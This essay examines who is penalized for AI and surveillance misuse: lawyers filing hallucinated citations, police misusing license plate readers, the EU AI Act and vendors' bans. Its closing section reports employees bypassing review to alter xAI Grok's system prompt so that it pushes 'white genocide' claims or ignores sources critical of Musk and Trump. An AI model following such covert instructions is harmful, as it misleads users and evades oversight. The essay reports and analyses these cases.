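Courts have punished lawyers for careless use of AI far more often than police departments have punished officers. Generative AI tools sometimes invent court decisions or misstate real ones, errors called hallucinations. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its citations. Opposing lawyers and judges have reason to look those citations up, and a judge who finds a fake one usually says so in a public order. False citations are therefore much more likely to be caught than improper license plate searches, although nobody knows how many go unnoticed.

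The first widely known case of false citations from AI was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, an injury suit against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their brief cited decisions that did not exist. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He found that they had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and making misleading statements to the court. The software developer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he linked to a long list of new cases (Willison, 2025).

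In *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers from the large firm Butler Snow were defending Alabama's former prison commissioner, and one of them added unchecked ChatGPT citations to two motions. In July 2025 the federal judge, Anna Manasco, wrote that if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be "so many cases to cite". She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, one of whom led the practice group. She also removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and ordered them to give her ruling to their other clients and to judges in their other cases. She did not sanction the firm, which she found had acted reasonably.

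Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has kept a database since 2025 of court decisions involving material hallucinated by AI. In most of them, the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and in a few it only suspected this. He had identified 2,334 decisions worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

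Most entries involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analyzed the 1,492 US entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved such people and 587 involved lawyers. The pattern looks similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classed 64 percent of his entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18 percent as involving lawyers.

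### What being caught costs a lawyer

Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money. The median sum is $3,000, and the largest is $110,204, in a case where the judge called a lawyer's partial correction a coverup. Many of the other entries are warnings. One federal appeals panel only reminded a lawyer to take care, though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*).

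Penalties of this size may not make checking worthwhile even when false citations are likely to be caught. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of the citations from early models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best model, from mid-2024, but was 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

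Suppose a lawyer files a brief with ten citations from the 2024 model, and checking them would take $600 of the lawyer's time. If the errors are independent, the brief has a 12 percent chance of containing at least one false citation. If there is a 50 percent chance that anyone notices, the lawyer gets caught about 6 percent of the time. Skipping the check then saves money on average unless getting caught costs more than about $10,000, which is over three times the median sum. With GPT-5.1, the brief has a 49 percent chance of containing a false citation, so the break-even cost is only about $2,400. A more accurate tool therefore gives the lawyer more financial reason to skip the check.

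This calculation leaves out lost clients and embarrassment, which probably hurt a lawyer more than the fine. Judge Manasco's order to circulate her ruling increases both.

Carelessness also has causes that penalties do not remove. Liu and colleagues cite lawyers who told courts they had lacked time to check. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that many lawyers had not understood that the tools could be wrong. Products built for lawyers do not fully solve the problem either. Some vendors advertised theirs as free of hallucinations, but an evaluation found errors in 17 to 33 percent of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

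Courts often punish a lawyer's response to getting caught more than the original mistake. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern served a 90-day suspension. Punishing lies will probably deter better than punishing mistakes, since lawyers choose whether to lie. This approach resembles the discount that Arlen and Kraakman proposed for firms that report their own misconduct.

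### Penalties for firms and supervisors

In 2026 several courts penalized or imposed duties on more than the lawyer who had used the tool.

| Case | Court and date | Individuals | Firm or supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | The firm faces a two-year certification requirement |
| *Fuller v. Hyde School* | Federal court in Maine, May 2026 | Required training | New firm procedures and a certification |
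| *Payne v. State* | Supreme Court of Georgia, May 2026 | A prosecutor cannot appear before the court for six months | The court vacated the trial judge's order |
| Unnamed dispute | Federal court in Delaware, 2026 | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | Local counsel broke conduct rules too but paid nothing |

The first entry comes from Vaquill and the next two from Charlotin. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, local counsel in the Delaware case received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The judge therefore made some allowance for time pressure.

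Penalizing a firm differs from penalizing the lawyer only in some cases. Pfefferkorn found that half of the 129 firms in her sample were solo practices, where the lawyer and the firm are the same person. Another 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. Large firms may be rare in the sample because they employ people to check citations, which would be evidence that institutional controls work. But small practices also dominate the profession, which could explain the pattern, and she did not have the number of filings by firms of each size.

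For a solo lawyer, the control would have to come from a vendor or the court. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could check citations. Their best system, which could search legal databases, caught 84 percent of the errors they had planted in excerpts from real briefs. But judging by its score, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and a lawyer with no time to check citations might soon start ignoring them.

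### Whether the sanctions deterred anyone

Judge Manasco treated the growing number of cases as proof that fines had failed. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October. But these are counts of court decisions, which would rise fivefold if ten times as many lawyers used AI and the share who were careless fell by half. Charlotin also started collecting cases only in 2025, so he may have missed many earlier ones, and judges have since learned what to look for.

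Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is one way to separate the effect of deterrence from that of growing AI use. Both groups use similar tools, but people who represent themselves have no license to lose, and courts seldom fine them. The table below uses Pfefferkorn's and Vaquill's counts of the same database, made a year apart. The last row covers 45 US entries in Charlotin's database, dated April 22 to May 6, 2026.

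| US entries | Lawyers | People representing themselves |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 114 | 160 |
| October 2026 | 587 | 885 |
| Growth | 5.1 times | 5.5 times |
| Sum of money recorded, spring 2026 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 27 |

The two groups grew at almost the same rate, although lawyers faced much harsher penalties. If sanctions had halved lawyers' rate of careless filing over that year, lawyers' use of AI would have had to grow almost twice as fast as other litigants' use to produce these figures. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the sanctions had little effect. The comparison can't rule out a modest effect, or one that began before October 2025.

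Evidence from research papers supports the idea that growing AI use drives the count of false citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found more nonexistent references in scientific fields where authors appeared to use AI more. The correlation was 0.44, so AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between fields.

The quarterly count may now be falling. Charlotin's database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth, according to Robert. Some of the decline will disappear as Charlotin finds older cases. In late December 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions (Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), but it now contains about 944 from before 2026, a third more. The third quarter would need only 23 percent more cases to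 match the first. But the fourth quarter is on pace for only about 200, so part of the decline is probably real.

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement, but the newest model they tested dates from late 2025. Tougher sanctions over the same period could also have contributed. Better tools should reduce cases among both lawyers and non-lawyers, while deterrence should reduce them mainly among lawyers. Splitting the quarterly counts by type of party would test this.

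Errors may also be changing into forms that are harder to find. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who had submitted invented quotations and supposedly corrected the brief by removing the quotation marks, but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. A legal database search exposes an invented case at once, but someone has to read a real case to see that a lawyer misdescribed it. If lawyers check only that cases exist, the count of detected errors will fall faster than the actual number.

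The true rate is the number of false citations divided by the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody has counted. The legal software company Clio reports about 955 known cases among roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023 (*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, 2026). That is one in 42,000, but most of the 40 million probably involved no AI, and many never required a brief. A researcher could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of briefs each month and checking whether every cited case exists. Running the check in Judge Manasco's district and in similar districts, before and after July 2025, would test whether her harsher penalties worked. The only evidence so far is an anecdote from April 2026, when another judge in her district admonished a lawyer over a false quotation.

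## Whom current laws and AI companies' rules penalize

The judges who fined lawyers for invented citations relied on court rules much older than AI tools. Newer laws specifically cover AI or license plate readers, and each tends to penalize one party. US criminal statutes punish the operator, while the European Union's AI Act fines the organization that uses the system. Vendors' contracts mostly leave responsibility with the customer. A rule works best when it is enforced and when the party it penalizes could have prevented the misuse and has a reason to report it.

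### Crimes an operator can commit

Georgia has one of the clearest statutes. According to the 2022 text on Justia, it punishes anyone who knowingly requests, uses, obtains or tries to obtain police license plate data "under false pretenses" or for any purpose other than law enforcement. Each offense is a "misdemeanor of a high and aggravated nature", which in Georgia carries up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $5,000. The Georgia Attorney General's Office (2018) told police to fingerprint everyone charged with the offense, which helps put the charge on a record that later employers can find.

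The word "requests" covers an employee without a login who asks a colleague to run a search, as happened in Hall County. Because false pretenses are enough, a prosecutor who proves that an officer invented a reason should not also have to prove why the officer wanted the data. The statute does not cover careless use, since an officer who acts on a misread plate is still doing police work.

Federal law gives prosecutors much less power to punish misuse. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, ran a license plate search in exchange for money, which his department's policy forbade. Federal prosecutors won a felony conviction against him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, six to three.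 It held that a person "exceeds authorized access" only by taking information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to that person, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so his reason for using it did not matter.

An officer who looks up an ex-girlfriend with his own login therefore probably commits no crime under that law. An officer who borrows a colleague's login might commit one, as might a former employee who uses an account that still works. Whether the typical stalking case is a crime depends on state law.

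### The gap in Idaho

The Idaho Legislature's *Automated license plate readers*, passed in 2025, bans personal use of the data, requires a log of every search and orders audits twice a year. A person who misuses the data faces discipline, administrative penalties and criminal prosecution "if applicable", but the law does not define a crime or set a sentence.

George Oppedyk, the Jerome County sheriff who repeatedly looked up his wife's car, fell into that gap. East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife’s vehicle* reports that in July 2025 the lieutenant in charge of the system noticed hundreds of searches for one vehicle, all labeled "test". He told the chief deputy, Gary Taylor, who notified the state attorney general's office. Taylor said the sheriff's office rarely ran tests and normally used county vehicles for them. The attorney general's letter cites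 about 152 searches in a month, and the logs show more than 700 between early July and mid-September.

Attorney General Raúl Labrador declined to charge the sheriff, then told the Washington Post that he was working with legislators to close this "gap in the law", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A statute like Georgia's would give prosecutors a crime to charge. They would still have to persuade a jury that the tests were a pretext, though 700 tests on one private car would make that easier.

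The attorney general's office also said it has no authority over policy violations. Only the neighboring police department in Twin Falls, whose cameras the sheriff had also searched, imposed a quick penalty. Taylor did not tell its chief, Matthew Hicks, about the searches until February 2026 because state investigators had asked him to wait. Hicks cut off the whole sheriff's office's access to the cameras and restored it 48 hours later, after the office had removed the sheriff from the system, adopted a written policy and handed over its last two audits. The sheriff had apparently kept his login for about seven months after the lieutenant noticed the searches.

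Hicks's penalty affected an office whose own staff had reported the sheriff, and a longer cutoff might have discouraged other deputies from speaking up. But the cutoff was short and ended as soon as the office made specific changes. Any department that shares its cameras can impose the same kind of penalty on a partner without a lawsuit or a new law.

In states without a law like Georgia's, prosecutors have to charge the conduct as another offense. In Leechburg, Pennsylvania, Officer Michael McSherry sent his wife a screenshot of her license plate from a Flock competitor's system, with the message "Plate readers dont lie". She said that the police department and the district attorney's office dismissed her warnings. Days later, according to a police report that he disputes, he confronted her with a gun. He pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression and served about 11 months in jail.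 In Wisconsin, a sheriff's deputy who searched for a colleague's plate 16 times in one day lost his job but had faced no criminal charges.

An operator has no reason to report the crime, so enforcement depends on victims, colleagues and employers. Prosecutors have brought dozens of cases, and none of the rules for institutions or vendors has been enforced as much.

### When a private employer pays for an employee's snooping

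Courts disagree about whether the personal-motive exception to vicarious liability protects a private employer when an employee uses its database to look up someone they know.

In *Walgreen Co. v. Hinchy* (2014), a pharmacist in Indiana had looked up the prescription records of a woman who had a child with the pharmacist's boyfriend. A jury held the pharmacist and Walgreens jointly responsible for $1.44 million. The Indiana Court of Appeals upheld the verdict, partly because looking up records on the company's computer was the same kind of act as the pharmacist's ordinary work. By that reasoning, a security company could be liable for a guard who used its cameras to follow an ex-girlfriend.

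New York's highest court ruled the opposite way in the same year. In *Doe v. Guthrie Clinic*, a nurse had recognized a patient as her sister-in-law's boyfriend and texted the sister-in-law about his sexually transmitted disease. The court ruled that the clinic was not automatically liable, because the nurse had acted for personal reasons, but that a clinic could still be liable for its own carelessness in hiring, training or supervising staff. The United Kingdom's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2020. An auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, who held a grudge against the company, had posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 employees online, and the court held that Morrisons did not have to compensate them.

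Employers could have made all three wrongs harder by limiting or reviewing access to the records. The Indiana rule gives them a stronger reason to do so, but liability can also discourage them from looking for misuse. Federal privacy rules partly address this problem in health care by requiring hospitals and pharmacies to tell patients about most improper uses of their records, normally within 60 days. No comparable federal rule requires a police department to tell a driver that an officer has looked up her car for personal reasons.

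### Laws that require audits

In theory, state laws that require police to audit license plate searches suit institutions well, because a department can always check its own log, but enforcement is weak. Idaho's statute does not require departments to send their audit results to anyone and sets no penalty for skipping audits. The Jerome County office did not adopt its written policy until Twin Falls insisted.

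A directive from New Jersey's attorney general requires every agency that uses the cameras to finish an audit by January 31 each year, according to Government Technology. By March 31, a state coordinator must publish a list of the agencies that did so, with the number of violations and citizen complaints at each. The state has missed that deadline. It has also had to rewrite the standards repeatedly as the technology changed, and was working on a third revision in 2026. North Carolina's 2015 law requires audits and reports on how the system is used and how well it works, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

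A public count of violations shows residents which departments have found misuse, but a department that checks thoroughly will seem worse than one that barely checks. A state could correct for this by also publishing how many searches each department checked and how it chose them. Residents could then see, for example, that an audit that found no violations had checked only 50 searches, which is weak evidence of compliance.

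### The EU's fines on organizations that use AI

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Recital 13* defines a "deployer" as any person, company or public authority using an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is "a personal non-professional activity". An employee at work normally uses a tool under the employer's authority, so the Act's fines fall on the employer. The Act sets no fine for the employee, but the employer can discipline them under ordinary employment law. A police officer's search for an ex-girlfriend is personal, so the force could argue that the Act does not cover it.

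The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for biometric identification, hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Face recognition can therefore be high-risk, but a system that only reads license plates probably is not, because a plate is not a biometric feature. A lawyer's use of a chatbot to write a brief is probably not high-risk either, since the Act's category for the justice system covers tools that assist judges.

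The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what an organization must do with a high-risk system:

- use it according to the vendor's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor how it works, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities
- keep the logs that the system generates for at least six months, if it controls them

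These duties address careless use more than abuse. An organization has to keep its logs, but the article does not require it to check them for employees' personal searches. The six-month minimum is also shorter than some stalking cases. The searches in Braselton went on for about 13 months, so a department that kept logs for only six months would have lost the first half of the evidence.

Police must follow extra rules when they run face recognition on recorded images. They generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, but not when they are first trying to identify a suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offense. Many of the American wrongful arrests began with that kind of search, so the approval rule would not have stopped them. Another rule might have stopped them, because it bars police from basing a decision that legally harms a person solely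 on the system's output. That rule resembles the condition that Detroit accepted in its settlement with Robert Williams.

An organization that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For smaller companies the lower limit applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a police force may owe nothing for a breach that could cost a private security company millions.

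The Act partly addresses the worry that liability discourages monitoring. Authorities setting a fine should consider whether the organization itself reported the breach, what precautions it had taken and whether it acted intentionally. But the Act sets no fixed discount for reporting, so a company cannot calculate how much reporting would reduce its fine. Supplying false or misleading information to an authority carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover. Police have less to report than companies, because the duty to report incidents does not cover their sensitive operational data.

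None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Date | What starts to apply to organizations that use AI |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2, 2026 | Duties to disclose some uses of AI |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
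| December 2, 2027 | The duties above, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as face recognition |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties, for high-risk systems built into regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | The deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

The last row matters most for the police. The duties cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, but vendors and public authorities must make systems meant for public bodies comply by August 2030. A force that bought face recognition software in 2025 could therefore have five years before the duties apply to it. These duties can have no enforcement record before December 2027.

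The Omnibus also weakened a duty that directly concerns careless use. Organizations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Now they have to take measures to "support" that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some of the detectives who treated a face recognition match as an identification seem to have lacked that kind of training. The disclosure duties that took effect in August 2026, described in Angene's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (2026), concern telling people about AI and would do little to stop an employee from misusing it.

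### Vendors and their contracts

Police departments that buy Flock's system agree in their contracts to use it only for "bona fide investigations". An improper search is therefore a breach by the department, even though Flock could have required a case number from the start. Flock's CEO, Garrett Langley, told Forbes in 2025, "I don't think it's our job to police the police." Flock also says it is not responsible for requiring warrants.

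Companies that sell general-purpose AI use similar terms. OpenAI's terms of use tell users to check output for accuracy before relying on it, and forbid using output about a person for important decisions such as hiring or lending. Under these terms, a lawyer who files an invented citation is responsible for the failure, though the terms do nothing to make checking citations faster.

Vendors are rarely criminally liable for their customers' crimes. To prosecute a company for helping a customer commit a crime, the government generally has to prove that the company intended the crime to succeed, not just that it knew about it, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*. The article contrasts two cases. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution ads to help customers avoid detection, and several of them pleaded guilty or were convicted. Federal prosecutors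 also charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had treated those pharmacies like any other customer.

A camera company that sells the same search tool to every department looks much more like FedEx. Prosecutors might have a case if the company had helped an officer hide his searches, but accepting "hehehe" as the reason for a search is probably not enough.

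Prosecutors have also tended to charge the nearest person when a machine itself causes harm. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber could also have made it less likely, for example by putting a second person in the car, as it had done earlier. The result fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

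### How AI companies punish their users

AI companies can withdraw their product much faster than courts can act. Their usage policies ban some of the conduct that got police officers into trouble. For example, Anthropic's policy forbids tracking a person's physical location without consent, and OpenAI's forbids building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. The penalties range from closing one account to restricting a product for everyone.

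| Penalty | Example | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a user's account | Anthropic banned a hacker who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations (2025) | The company's own monitoring |
| Cutting off a customer | OpenAI suspended the toy company FoloToy (2025) | Tests by a consumer group |
| Withdrawing some services from a customer | Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit (2025) | A newspaper investigation |
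| Limiting a product for everyone | xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing (2026) | Public anger and pressure from regulators |

A vendor can penalize an institution, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, a company that sold a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that the bear would talk to children about sex and tell them where to find knives and matches. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which withdrew the bear from sale and brought it back about a week later after what it described as a safety review. FoloToy could have run PIRG's tests itself. The suspension gave other toymakers a reason to run such tests, though OpenAI acted only after an outsider had found the problem.

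Microsoft acted after The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records but not the customer's data, because it promises customers privacy. Such promises limit what any vendor can learn about misuse at a business or government agency. Vendors can more easily close an individual user's account, because they often scan individual users' conversations for signs of abuse.

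Closing an account does little to someone who can open another or switch to a competitor. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign went ahead with other tools. The user was apparently doing what his employer, a foreign police force, wanted, so the ban punished him for the institution's misuse. OpenAI could not penalize the police force itself.

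The companies publish these cases voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024, and Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts. A company has some reason to report the abuse it catches, because the reports make its monitoring look effective, but much less reason to report what it missed. Outsiders cannot check what share of abuse it catches.

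The reports also concentrate on hacking, fraud and propaganda. No AI company appears to have announced that it suspended a lawyer for filing invented citations or a police officer for relying on a chatbot. Careless users break the terms too, but the company would rarely know, and it would lose paying customers by acting against them.

### An unauthorized change at xAI

Misuse can also come from inside an AI company. On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions it follows in every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic and broke the company's internal rules.

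xAI already required a review of changes to the prompt, and whoever made this one had got around it. The company announced three steps. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could see changes, add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the employee or mention any discipline.

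A similar incident had happened three months earlier, in February 2025, when users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking. Publicly blaming one person did not prevent the May incident. If xAI had started requiring a second person's approval for prompt changes in February, and enforced it in the software, the change in May would have been much harder to make.

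The law would probably not have punished the employee. Under *Van Buren*, someone with permission to edit the prompt might not have exceeded authorized access by skipping a review, although this could depend on whether the review was only a written rule or a technical barrier. xAI had little choice but to admit the problem, because thousands of people had already seen Grok's answers. An employee who quietly read users' private conversations would leave no public evidence, so only the company could find and report the misconduct.

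The new checks covered only unauthorized changes, so they did not apply to bad changes that the company had approved. For about 16 hours in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologized and blamed its own update, which had reactivated old instructions. The published prompts helped outsiders work out what had gone wrong, but nobody had stopped the update before it reached the public.
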